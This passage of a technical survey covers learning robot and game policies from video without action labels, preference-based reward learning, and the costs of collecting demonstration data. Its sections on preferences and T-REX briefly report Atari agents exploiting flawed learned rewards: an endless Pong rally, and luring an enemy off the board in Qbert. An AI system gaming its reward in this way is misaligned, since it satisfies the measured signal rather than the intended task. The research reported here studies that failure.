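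Kidambi and colleagues show why the number of actions matters so much. In their example, the learner chooses one of A buttons, and one button leads to a good state more often than the rest. Even from unlimited recordings of the expert, the learner can find out only how often the good state can occur, so it still has to try the buttons. They prove that, in the worst case, its total loss over T practice runs is at least of the order of √(AT), or √(A/T) per run. Ignoring constants, bringing the average loss down to 0.1 takes 500 runs with five buttons and 100,000 with a thousand. BC's data requirement grows only with the logarithm of A, so going from five buttons to a thousand would raise it about fourfold. Steering angles are easier to learn than these buttons because neighbouring angles have similar effects.

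MobILE learns a forward model, P(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on who collected the data. It trains a policy inside this model to match the expert's states, with a bonus for actions whose effects are uncertain. In practice, the bonus is larger where two separately trained models disagree. In the paper that introduced it, MobILE matched or beat BC and GAIL on five simulated tasks, although only they saw the expert's actions. It also did better than BCO, GAIfO and ILPO. Without the bonus, it learned slowly or failed. BC nearly solved most of these tasks with no environment interaction, but it struggled on a version of CartPole with random dynamics, which MobILE solved.

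Missing actions can also increase the number of demonstrations needed. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, prove this using an example with a good state and a bad state. The expert spends slightly more than half its time, about 1/2 + ε, in the good state. If ε is 0.01, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 observations to tell which state the expert prefers. If actions are recorded and the expert is deterministic, the number of observations needed grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so the learner needs on the order of 100. Unlimited interaction with the environment does not remove this difference, because it provides no information about which state the expert prefers.

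### Labels exchanged for practice

BCO collects interaction data for its inverse model only once, and the model can then label any number of runs. If collecting that data took a real robot 14 hours, as for Ant, an operator could record about 1,000 labelled demonstrations in the same time, at the 48 seconds per demonstration reported in *Real2Sem2Real*. Cowling's robot arm needed only about 100 demonstrations for its ball-and-basket task, so teleoperation would be the better choice for a single task like that.

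BCO becomes more attractive if one model can label thousands of existing recordings across many tasks, or if the practice can take place in a simulator. GAIfO's practice is harder to reuse, because it trains a policy for one set of demonstrations and needs new practice for the next task. ILPO may need only seconds of practice, but it requires many recordings and actions simple enough to represent with a few codes.

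## Inferring actions for large video collections

BCO's inverse dynamics model learned from the learner's own practice, so it was unreliable for anything the learner could not yet do. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) replaced that practice with recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. There is an enormous amount of Minecraft video online, but it rarely comes with a record of which keys the players pressed.

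### Labelling 70,000 hours of Minecraft

VPT has four steps:

1. Paid players (contractors) play the game while a program records the screen, every key press and every mouse movement.
2. An inverse dynamics model learns from these recordings to infer the action at each frame.
3. The model labels a much larger collection of online video.
4. A policy learns from the labelled video by ordinary BC.

The contractors earned $20 an hour, so the 1,962 hours of play used to train the inverse model cost about $40,000. Web searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" found roughly 270,000 hours of video. Baker and colleagues discarded clips from other game modes and clips with a logo or the player's face over the picture, which left about 70,000 hours. They trained the filter on 8,800 screenshots that workers had sorted by hand for a total of $320.

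The inverse model inferred key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement on contractor play kept out of training. Each hour of logged play made it possible to label about 36 hours of video. At $20 an hour, paying people to play for 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million.

Even $40,000 was probably more than necessary. Baker and colleagues trained further inverse models on smaller amounts of logged play, used each to label the same 3,000 hours of video, and cloned a policy from each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing unless the inverse model was trained on at least 10 hours of logged play. They improved quickly up to 100 hours, which cost $2,000, and hardly at all after that. These costs exclude computation, and training the main policy took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

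### Why later frames help

A player facing a tree may chop it, walk round it or open the inventory. A policy can't tell which from the frames up to that moment, so it has to learn how often players do each in every kind of situation. If the three choices are equally likely, even a perfect policy has a log loss of about 1.1 for that decision. But an inverse model also sees the next frame. If that frame shows the inventory, the player must have pressed the inventory key, and the model's loss can be close to zero.

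The inverse model therefore only has to learn what each key does, and the rules of the game are much simpler than the range of things people do in it. Trained on the same recordings, it needed about a hundredth as much data as a BC policy to predict actions equally well. It took 128 frames (6.4 seconds) as input at a time and labelled only the middle 64, so that nearly every labelled frame had at least a second and a half of video on either side. The policy can't use later frames because they haven't happened yet during play.

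The source of the inverse model's training data also matters. Collecting a single log requires holding down the attack button for 60 frames. A learner that pressed it at random half the time would do this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so training data from random practice would almost never include a log being collected. The contractors reached most of the relevant situations by playing, and the inverse model needed no retraining while the policy learned.

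### From planks to diamond tools

Before any fine-tuning, the cloned policy could chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and occasionally make a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. Players do nothing in 35% of frames, but early versions of the policy often did nothing in more than 95%, much as Cowling's robot learned to wait. Removing idle frames from the training data improved the policy.

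Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy by BC on two smaller datasets. One was about 3,000 hours of online video from the start of a game, labelled by the inverse model. Fine-tuning on it increased the number of crafting tables the policy made by a factor of 2.5 but produced no new skills. The other, which cost about $8,000, was 420 hours of contractors building a simple house. Fine-tuning on this dataset increased the number of crafting tables by a factor of 213, and the policy began to make wooden and stone tools. The contractor data's exact labels may have helped, but the house-building task also required much more crafting, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the larger gain.

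The large video collection still mattered. Policies trained from scratch on up to 1,000 hours of contractor play, with the true actions, made no crafting tables before fine-tuning. Policies did so only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video. Only the policy trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools, and only after fine-tuning, but it was also seven times as large as the others.

The final stage used RL, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes (24,000 actions) to make one, and the policy had ten minutes. A policy trained with RL from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. When RL started from the policy fine-tuned on early-game video, the resulting policy obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal obtained these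 items in 57%, 15% and 12% of games.

This stage took about 14 billion environment steps, equivalent to 22 years of play at normal speed. A penalty kept the policy close to the cloned one throughout. Without the penalty, the policy lost later skills while training on earlier ones, and never progressed beyond making crafting tables.

### Latent action models

VPT works because the contractors and the people in the videos use the same controls. The same approach is possible for a robot if the unlabelled recordings show that robot. In *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model*, He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) used the recorded actions from only 10% of the runs in a simulated benchmark, and a teacher policy predicted the rest from the images and instructions. Their method trains on a prediction only if it suits the instruction, is physically possible and fits the change to the next image. The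 final policy succeeded in 89.0% of attempts, 8 percentage points more than one fine-tuned on the labelled runs alone.

A video of a person washing up offers no such starting point, since nobody can log robot commands for a human hand. Latent action models instead learn their own codes for the changes between frames, as ILPO did for simple games and control tasks. Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos*, trace the current design to LAPO and Genie, two systems from 2024. LAPO used the codes to train policies, while Genie used them to make generated video controllable. LAPA (2025) brought the design to robots. Dai, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ConLA*, describe the steps that LAPA and its successors share:

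1. An encoder receives two frames from a video, usually a fraction of a second apart, and produces a short list of numbers, z.
2. A bottleneck limits how much z can contain. LAPA replaces z with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Many later models keep z continuous but allow it only a few numbers.
3. A decoder receives the earlier frame and z, and predicts the later frame. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and real frames.
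4. The trained encoder labels the whole video collection with codes. A policy then learns by BC to predict the code from the current frame and a written instruction.
5. The policy trains on robot demonstrations with real actions, which teach it the motor commands for the robot.

The bottleneck is needed because the encoder could otherwise pass the whole later frame to the decoder. In one recent model, a frame has 230,400 numbers and the code has 32. Because the decoder already has the earlier frame, those 32 numbers are used most efficiently when they describe what changed. Ideally, moving a hand to the right would get a similar code in any kitchen.

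ILPO learns to map its codes to actions by acting in the environment. LAPA learns this mapping from labelled robot demonstrations instead, so its training requires teleoperation but no environment steps.

### Robot results in 2026

In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more human video improves a robot policy. They trained a latent action model on 23,300 hours of first-person video, then used it to label 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 hours for training the policy, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. An AgiBot G1 robot attempted three tasks, involving a mouse pad, headphones and a cup, 20 times each.

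The robot succeeded in 55.0% of attempts without human video, 63.3% with 1,000 hours of it, 80.0% with 3,000 hours, and 85.0% with 5,000 hours. Extra training on the robot data, using as much computation as the video stage, gave 53.3%, so the gain did not come from longer training. When the labels came from tracked hand movements instead, the success rate was 75.0% with 3,000 hours and 55.0% with 5,000 hours.

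Each percentage comes from 60 attempts, so it is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The overall improvement is well beyond chance, but the last step from 80.0% to 85.0% is only three more successes, and success on the cup task fell from 95% to 75%.

All these policies also trained on 250 hours of labelled robot data (162,767 episodes) and 50 demonstrations of each test task. For comparison, DROID's 50 collectors took a year to record 350 hours. The video stage took about 8,000 H200 GPU-hours, including training the latent action model and labelling the video.

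Hausdörfer and colleagues used much less data but recorded it with two synchronised cameras. A single camera barely registers a hand moving straight towards it, while a second camera at the side captures the movement clearly. Their encoder combines both views into one code. The policy later needs only one external camera and one on the robot's wrist.

They recorded 50 human demonstrations for each of six new tasks, and 1,000 human and 600 robot demonstrations of other tasks. With no robot demonstrations of the new tasks, the human videos raised success from 6% to 26%. With five robot demonstrations per task, they raised it from 23% to 42%. In a separate comparison, using two cameras instead of one raised success from 21% to 46%.

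The videos mainly improved the robot's choice of what to do. The share of attempts that failed because of a wrong plan, such as closing the gripper far from the object, fell from 52% to 23%. Missed grips accounted for more than half of the remaining failures. A grip changes few pixels, so the code may barely capture it, and a video of a human hand cannot show how a particular gripper should close.

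*WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many robot demonstrations human video can replace. Its policy learns from both at once. Robot demonstrations train it to output the right actions, while all the recordings, with or without actions, train it to predict how the scene will change. The robot attempted four tasks, including stacking blocks and inserting flowers, 30 times each.

With 50 teleoperated robot demonstrations per task, success was 63.3%. Adding 400 human videos raised it to 74.2%, almost the same as the 75.0% achieved with 200 robot demonstrations and no added videos. That gain is 13 attempts out of 120, so exactly how many robot demonstrations the videos can replace is uncertain. With both the videos and 200 robot demonstrations, success reached 83.3%, which suggests that the videos add something the extra demonstrations did not.

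| Study | Human video added | Labelled robot demonstrations | Success without the video | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 5,000 hours | 250 hours of general data, plus 50 per task | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Hausdörfer and colleagues | 50 demonstrations per task, plus 1,000 of other tasks | 600 of other tasks, none of the test tasks | 6% | 26% |
| Hausdörfer and colleagues | Same | 600 of other tasks, plus 5 per task | 23% | 42% |
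| Liu and colleagues | 400 videos | 50 per task | 63.3% | 74.2% |

### Camera motion and background

Training a latent action model favours any code that helps predict the next frame, whether or not the person in the video caused the change. In dashboard footage, for example, the car ahead looks larger if the driver accelerates or if the car ahead brakes. The same code could describe both, although only the acceleration is the driver's action.

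Large visual changes also affect the squared error more than small ones. If a moving hand changes 2% of the pixels and a slight turn of the camera changes 80% of them by similar amounts, describing the camera's movement reduces the error about forty times as much as describing the hand's. A code limited to a few numbers may therefore leave out the hand's movement.

Nikulin and colleagues state the objection in the title of their 2025 paper, *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. Distractors are changes in the picture unrelated to the action. In one example, Dai and colleagues took a code from one pair of frames and used it to predict the next frame in a different scene. The prediction failed because the code had stored the first scene's appearance instead of the movement.

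The LARY benchmark measures the problem by training a small network to predict a robot's movements from the codes. In *RynnVLA-Latent*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a mean squared error of 0.93 for LAPA, 0.55 for the newer DreamDojo and 0.38 for their own model. These errors are calculated for movement relative to the first frame because the arm's position is visible in the image and could otherwise reveal part of the answer.

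#### Adding some real labels

The most direct remedy is to train the encoder to predict real actions wherever a recording includes them. Hausdörfer and colleagues tested this in simulation, with actions available for one robot and only video for the others. The codes then predicted that robot's actions better than those of the other robots. Success rose by 5.0 points on tasks for which the robot had labelled demonstrations, but fell by 1.4 points on tasks that appeared only in the other robots' videos. Adding a second camera raised success on these video-only tasks by 15.1 points.

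Dai and colleagues use a less demanding label, the category of action, such as picking, placing or moving. Training makes the codes for clips in the same category more similar and those for clips in different categories less similar. They also give the model each pair of frames in reverse order. Reversal changes the movement but leaves the background much the same, which helps the model separate movement from background. With pretraining on human video alone, the method beat LAPA by 12.5 points on a simulated benchmark, and beat pretraining on real robot recordings by 1.1 points. It still needed a small set of robot demonstrations for the final stage.

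#### Using geometry

*GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of depth and motion to train the encoder, whose code must predict how points in the scene move in three dimensions and how surfaces turn. A separate network estimates these movements from the video, so nobody has to label them. For movement across the image, the method also subtracts the median shift. If most of the picture moves 5 pixels to the left because the camera turned, and the hand moves 12, this leaves 0 for the background and 7 for the hand. Adding the geometric targets reduced the error on LARY's robot movements from 0.46 to 0.29, measured without the correction for the arm's visible position.

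Zhao and colleagues use a separate code for camera motion. They train this code to predict how the camera moved and train the action code to be as little use as possible for predicting it. Without the second requirement, the error in predicting relative movement rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The separation is incomplete in practice. The policy still learns to predict all the codes, including the camera's, because together they predicted robot movements better than any single code did.

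A sharp predicted image is weak evidence that the code is useful. When Xiang and colleagues removed the part of their training that compares motion between frames, image quality hardly changed, but success on a simulated two-armed benchmark fell from 89.3% to 77.8%. They also removed clips dominated by camera movement from the policy's training data, and acknowledge that the method may fail on such footage. A large video collection may therefore contain far fewer useful hours than its total.

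Geometry does not remove the need for robot demonstrations either. Xie and colleagues pretrained on 19,860 hours of human video, then used 100 robot demonstrations to teach an arm to put a bowl on a plate. Cowling's ACT policy needed about as many for its ball-and-basket task, without pretraining on video. In familiar scenes, GeoLAM and Fast-WAM, a similar policy without latent actions, both succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. With a new bowl or a changed background, GeoLAM succeeded in 18 of 20 and Fast-WAM in 13, but the difference could be due to chance.

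## Cheaper ways to record or generate demonstrations

The robot policies trained on latent actions still needed teleoperated demonstrations, because video contains no motor commands. Equipment that measures a person's movements while filming them can reduce that need, because each frame then comes with something close to an action label.

### Handheld grippers

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, recorded demonstrations with a handheld, trigger-operated gripper. The parts of the 3D-printed gripper cost $73, and its GoPro camera and accessories cost $298. The robot uses the same fingers with a camera in the same position, so its images look almost the same as the recorded ones.

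The action label is the gripper's movement and the width of its opening. Software calculates the movement from the video and the camera's motion sensors, and reads the width from markers on the fingers. The calculated movement had an average error of about 6 mm and 3.5 degrees.

Each label describes movement relative to the gripper's current position, such as 5 cm forward, so it doesn't matter where in a room the recording took place. In a test with an espresso cup and saucer, a policy trained on these labels succeeded in all 20 attempts. One trained on positions measured from the robot's base succeeded in five, probably because the researchers could not align the two coordinate systems accurately enough.

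The timing also needs correcting, because recorded images and movements coincide exactly, but a robot receives images late and takes time to carry out commands. Chi and colleagues measured these delays and sent commands early to compensate. Without this correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

For the cup task, recording with the gripper was more than three times as fast as teleoperation with a SpaceMouse (a small joystick that also twists and tilts), though half as fast as using bare hands. Three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 30 locations in 12 person-hours, or about 31 seconds per demonstration. They carried only the 780-gram gripper between locations, whereas DROID's collectors had to move a robot into every new scene. The resulting policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts in two places that were not in its training data. A policy trained only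 on laboratory recordings failed every attempt in those places.

A person can still move the gripper in ways that a particular robot arm can't. If the position of the robot's base is known, a program can discard the recordings that exceed the arm's limits. On a different arm, the cup policy failed in 2 of 20 attempts, both times because a joint reached its limit.

The gripper also records force only indirectly, through the bending of its soft fingers. Later designs add equipment to address this, such as *RUMI* (2026), which gives the demonstrator haptic feedback.

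### From a tracked hand to robot joints

A head-mounted camera leaves both hands free, so people can record while doing ordinary work. The difficulty is converting the movements of a human hand into commands for a robot. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, do this for a robot hand with 22 independently controlled movements:

1. Software estimates the camera's position and orientation, C_t, at each moment t. It also locates 21 points on the hand, including the wrist, whose position and orientation relative to the camera are H_t.
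2. Combining the two gives the wrist's position and orientation in the room, W_t = C_t H_t. If the person's head turns while the hand stays still, the hand moves across the picture but W_t does not change.
3. The arm's label is W₀⁻¹W_t, the wrist's movement since the start of a short sequence. The robot's arm uses the same kind of command.
4. For the fingers, an optimisation program searches for robot joint angles that reproduce the shape of the hand as closely as possible within the robot's joint limits.

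Zheng and colleagues also tried simpler labels. Policies pretrained on wrist movement alone did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Training on fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small position errors could produce implausible joint angles and loosen the grip. Training on joint angles gave the most consistent results.

The converted label still doesn't record how hard the hand squeezes. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, says that human video lacks joint torques, touch and the exact limits of a robot's motors. The joint limits in step 4 stop a finger from bending too far, but they don't ensure that its motor is strong or fast enough for the movement.

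Better tracking makes the hand's position more accurate but does not recover the force. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset to record 829 hours of people doing tabletop tasks. The headset's calibrated cameras track every joint of each hand during recording. In November 2026 NVIDIA released Human-1M, which according to O'Shei contains 100,000 hours of first-person video with head and hand tracking, taken from an internal collection of one million hours.

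The video frames also need converting, because the robot's camera will show a robot arm where the video shows a human one. *HumanEgo* (2026) describes software that paints the human arm out of each frame and draws a virtual gripper in its place.

### The robot data that EgoScale still needed

Zheng and colleagues pretrained a policy on 20,854 hours of converted human video, then fine-tuned it with teleoperated robot demonstrations. They used 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as drawing liquid into a syringe, and 20 for rolling up a shirt. The average task score, which gives credit for partial completion, rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of human video to 71% with 20,000 hours and showed no sign of levelling off.

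The best results required an extra training stage on recordings of people and robots doing similar things in matching scenes. The recordings covered 344 tabletop tasks, with about 30 human recordings and five robot recordings of each, totalling 50 human hours and four robot hours. The people wore motion-capture gloves and wrist trackers, and the cameras matched the robot's, so these 50 hours required much more preparation than filming somebody at work.

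After this stage, the policy could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones. It scored 88% on folding a shirt and 55% on unscrewing bottle caps. The bottle task used three bottles, each with its own robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Policies that skipped either the large video collection or the matched stage failed at both tasks. The scores may include partial credit, because the paper's appendix describes a completion score for these tasks.

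Human video greatly reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed for a new task, but only after people had teleoperated the robot through hundreds of other tasks. Pretraining also used 256 NVIDIA GB200 processors.

### Filling in the contact with a simulator

In *Do as I Do*, Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026) try to infer the missing contact from how the object moves. Their method starts from ordinary video, without depth sensors or tracking gloves. Software tracks the hand, builds a three-dimensional model of the object from one frame and estimates the object's position in every other frame.

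A program then looks for robot movements that would move the object in the same way. It tries many random variations of a plan in a physics simulator, scores each by how closely the simulated hand and object follow the video, and shifts the plan towards the best ones. The variations get smaller as the search continues. Some other systems use RL instead. In both cases, simulating the physics rules out grips that look right but would drop the object.

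Errors in the estimated positions make the search difficult. If the hand's estimated position in the first frame is 2 cm too far from a whisk, the simulated whisk falls before the robot can grasp it. Paliwal and colleagues therefore hold the object in place at the start while the robot hand finds a grip. They also push the object at random, to rule out unstable grips, and penalise plans that fail to pick it up or put it down at the right time.

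On 655 movements reconstructed from video, an earlier search method succeeded 25% of the time. Holding the object at the start raised this to 66%, and all three changes together raised it to 71%. The test was lenient, allowing average errors of up to 10 cm in the object's position and 29 degrees in its orientation. Ten of the movements also worked on a real robot after the researchers aligned the starting positions by hand. They played back individual movements and did not train a policy on them.

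Little online video is suitable. Paliwal and colleagues took 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection meant to show hands using objects. Only 187 contained meaningful interaction, and only 83, about 14 minutes of video, were good enough to reconstruct. The method also assumes rigid objects and ignores the rest of the scene, so it can't account for obstacles such as a cupboard door.

A simulator can also multiply demonstrations that people have already recorded. MimicGen, a program from 2023, divides each demonstration into segments and ties each segment to one object. If a mug is 20 cm further to the left in a new scene, the program moves the grasping segment 20 cm to the left, joins it to the next segment and runs the result in simulation. It keeps only the runs that complete the task. MimicGen turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks.

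Both methods need special access, because the program must be able to set the objects' positions and run the same scene repeatedly. MimicGen also requires someone to build the simulated scene and define success. The generated demonstrations are only as realistic as the simulator, and contact between objects is hard to simulate accurately.

### Two hours of demonstrations for a factory task

BMW and the Swiss company mimic robotics used wearable-camera footage without converting it into actions. For *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) filmed 77 hours of people handling car parts with cameras on their torso and both wrists. This footage helped train a video model to predict how a scene will change. A smaller network then learned from teleoperated demonstrations to turn the video model's internal predictions into robot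 movements.

In one task, a two-armed robot had to pick soft foam covers from a bin and place them in a row of slots. It succeeded in 45% of attempts after one hour of teleoperated demonstrations, 77.5% (31 of 40) after two hours, and 95% after eight. By comparison, π0.5 succeeded in 2.5% of attempts after one hour of demonstrations, and a policy trained for this task alone succeeded in 7.5%. Even with 32 hours, π0.5 reached 82.5% and the single-task policy 70%.

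However, the two hours do not include the data used to train the video model, which had already trained on video from all 296 hours of the project's recordings, 219 of them from teleoperation. That video included all 32 hours of the foam-cover demonstrations, without the actions. A factory with only two hours of recordings of a new task would not have the other 30 hours of video. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) calls it an open question how much practice an unfamiliar job would take.

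Chisari and colleagues did not test the model without the wearable footage, so the footage's contribution is unknown. The robot succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts when the model kept predicting video while learning the robot's actions, compared with 13 of 20 when it did not predict video during that stage.

The new model's advantage over π0.5 also depended on the robot. With human-like hands, the new model averaged 82.8% over four tasks, compared with 27.6% for π0.5. With two-finger grippers, which are much more common in π0.5's training data, both models averaged 60% over two tasks.

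### What an hour of data costs

In China, preparing footage of people for robot training costs much more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. Another newsletter, *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, puts the going rate for an hour of data recorded on a robot at 500 to 1,000 yuan.

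| Item | Yuan per hour |
|---|---|
| Wage for filming household chores | 20 |
| Wage for recording with a handheld gripper | about 20 |
| Capturing human footage | about 100 |
| Preparing human footage | 500–700 |
| Buying data recorded on a robot | 500–1,000 |

By these figures, an hour of prepared human footage costs 600 to 800 yuan, about the same as an hour of robot data. The human footage usually contains more demonstrations per hour, because people work several times faster with their hands than through a robot's controls. But its labels are estimates rather than the exact commands recorded from a robot. The price comparison is rough, since the figure for human footage comes from one person and, according to the newsletter, China's robot-data centres may be selling below cost.

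Selling the same footage to several customers could spread the cost of preparation, but buyers often prevent this. EconoTimes reports that they may specify the lighting, background and even particular movements, and may demand exclusive rights.

The people who make the recordings receive a small part of these sums. A Rest of World article republished by Scroll describes Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her 50s who earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour filming herself doing chores for six hours a day. It is one of the few jobs she can combine with caring for her family. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports similar pay for people who record with handheld grippers.

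Work in the robot training centres is more repetitive. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarises a Rest of World report on a Shanghai company whose young employees wear virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. They fold clothes or open and close a microwave door hundreds of times, and call themselves "cyber-laborers".

In India, thousands of factory workers wear cameras while they do their normal jobs, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026). The recording takes little extra working time, but many workers fear surveillance and losing their jobs to the robots they are helping to train.

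### Learning from the robot's own failures

A robot can also produce new training examples while it works. DAgger needs an expert to label the states the learner reaches, but *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models to suggest the corrections. Its method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), relies on three models pretrained on human video. The policy predicts how the wrist should move and how far the hand should close. The dynamics model predicts how a given movement would change the scene, and the value model estimates how close a scene is to success.

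1. The robot attempts the task, and its successes and failures help adapt the dynamics and value models to its own body.
2. For a failed attempt, the program takes a state from which the robot could still have recovered and generates several possible corrections.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each correction, and the value model scores it.
4. The correction with the highest score becomes an action label for that state, and the policy trains on it.

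If the gripper closes just to the left of a sponge, the program might compare moving right, moving down and reopening the gripper. It would then choose the movement whose predicted result looks closest to holding the sponge, without anyone having to watch the attempt or take over.

DGAC raised average success from 40% to 81% across seven tasks on two robots, one mobile and one fixed in place. The tasks included opening a microwave and putting socks in a drawer. Chen and colleagues compared DGAC with other methods on five of the tasks. DGAC succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative, RISE, and 41.3% for BC on the expert demonstrations. RISE normally also uses human corrections, but the researchers left them out to make the comparison fair, so the results do not show that DGAC's corrections are as good as a person's.

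DGAC also improved a policy already trained on large amounts of robot data. It raised a fine-tuned π0.5 from 62.7% to 88.0%, only slightly above the 85.3% reached by the policy pretrained on human video.

DGAC removes the need for interactive labels, but it requires environment steps on a real robot because the robot has to fail before the policy can learn from the failure. Its labels also depend on a dynamics model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a sponge will stay in the gripper, the policy learns the wrong correction, and no expert is there to correct it.

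## Replacing human demonstrations with judgements or a teacher model

All the methods so far rely on someone who can perform the task, but judging a performance usually takes less skill. Few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can see whether it landed upright. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained such a robot to do backflips using only judgements of this kind.

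### Picking the better of two clips

Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The learner acts in the environment, and an RL method adjusts its policy to earn more of the estimated reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the learner, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or skips the pair.
3. A neural network called the reward model trains on the choices made so far, which updates the estimated reward.

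The reward model gives each step a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Two clips with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%. Training minimises log loss, which for a one-point lead is 0.31 if the person picks the higher-scoring clip and 1.31 if not. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

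The formula is the exponential rule from maximum entropy IRL, applied to two trajectories instead of all of them. The sum Z over all trajectories cancels out, so fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning and takes no environment steps, although finding a policy that earns the reward still requires them. As in GAIL, the reward and the policy improve together, so there is only about one RL problem to solve.

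The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and contractors who did not know the algorithm made most of the comparisons. With 700 comparisons per robot task, the learner nearly matched RL trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, it equalled or beat ordinary RL in some games and fell well short in others. A comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

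Each Atari learner also took 50 million environment steps, or about 39 days of play at normal speed, of which the human judges saw roughly 0.5%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computation and $36 in labour, so even free judgements would have cut the bill by little more than half. On a real robot, practice would make up most of the cost.

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. In the racing game Enduro, human judgements worked better as a reward than the true score. The score rises only when the car overtakes another, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance, but the contractors also favoured clips in which the car was getting closer to the one ahead.

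As with DAgger, the person has to stay available throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model had no data on the situations that a better policy reaches. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) notes that imitation alone cannot take a learner far beyond human performance. It combines preferences with demonstrations, first imitating the demonstrations and then improving the policy with a reward model. T-REX, from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), gets its comparisons from the demonstrations themselves.

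Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a learner trained on recordings of a mediocre driver will be mediocre too. T-REX instead learns a reward that ranks better demonstrations above worse ones. Suppose a driver completes a course in 90 seconds, then 80, then 70. A reward that ranks these runs correctly may favour whatever made the later ones faster, and RL could then use it to find a 60-second run, faster than any of the demonstrations.

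1. Somebody ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A program cuts short clips from pairs of demonstrations and labels the clip from the higher-ranked one as better.
3. A reward model trains on these labels, using the same formula as before.
4. RL trains a policy on the learned reward.

Some labels in the second step are wrong, because a poor run can contain a good moment. But cutting clips produces many more training pairs. Twelve demonstrations of an Atari game give only 66 pairs of whole runs, from which Brown and colleagues usually cut 6,000 pairs of clips. The recordings did not need action labels, and nobody had to watch the learner during training. The RL stage then ran for 50 million frames. The table gives game scores, and those for T-REX are from the best of three training runs.

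| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but the demonstrations came from partly trained RL programs and were ranked by their true scores. With recordings of novice human players, also ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human run in three of five games.

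The learned rewards were sometimes flawed. In Pong, the reward model rewarded long games, much like the endless rallies described above. In Qbert, the agent got its high score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The reward model had extrapolated poorly in that game, so the high score was partly luck.

Rankings by people are less accurate. Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare pairs of Atari demonstrations, with six votes per pair. The majority choices agreed with the true ranking between 63% and 88% of the time. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. For the simulated robots, they also ranked runs by when they occurred in the demonstrator's training, assuming later ones were better. This needed no judge and worked about as well as the true ranking on most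 tasks.

### The same costs in a language model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied both demonstrations and comparisons to GPT-3. The result, InstructGPT, went through three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the model trained on them with log loss.
2. **Reward modelling.** Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the rankings.
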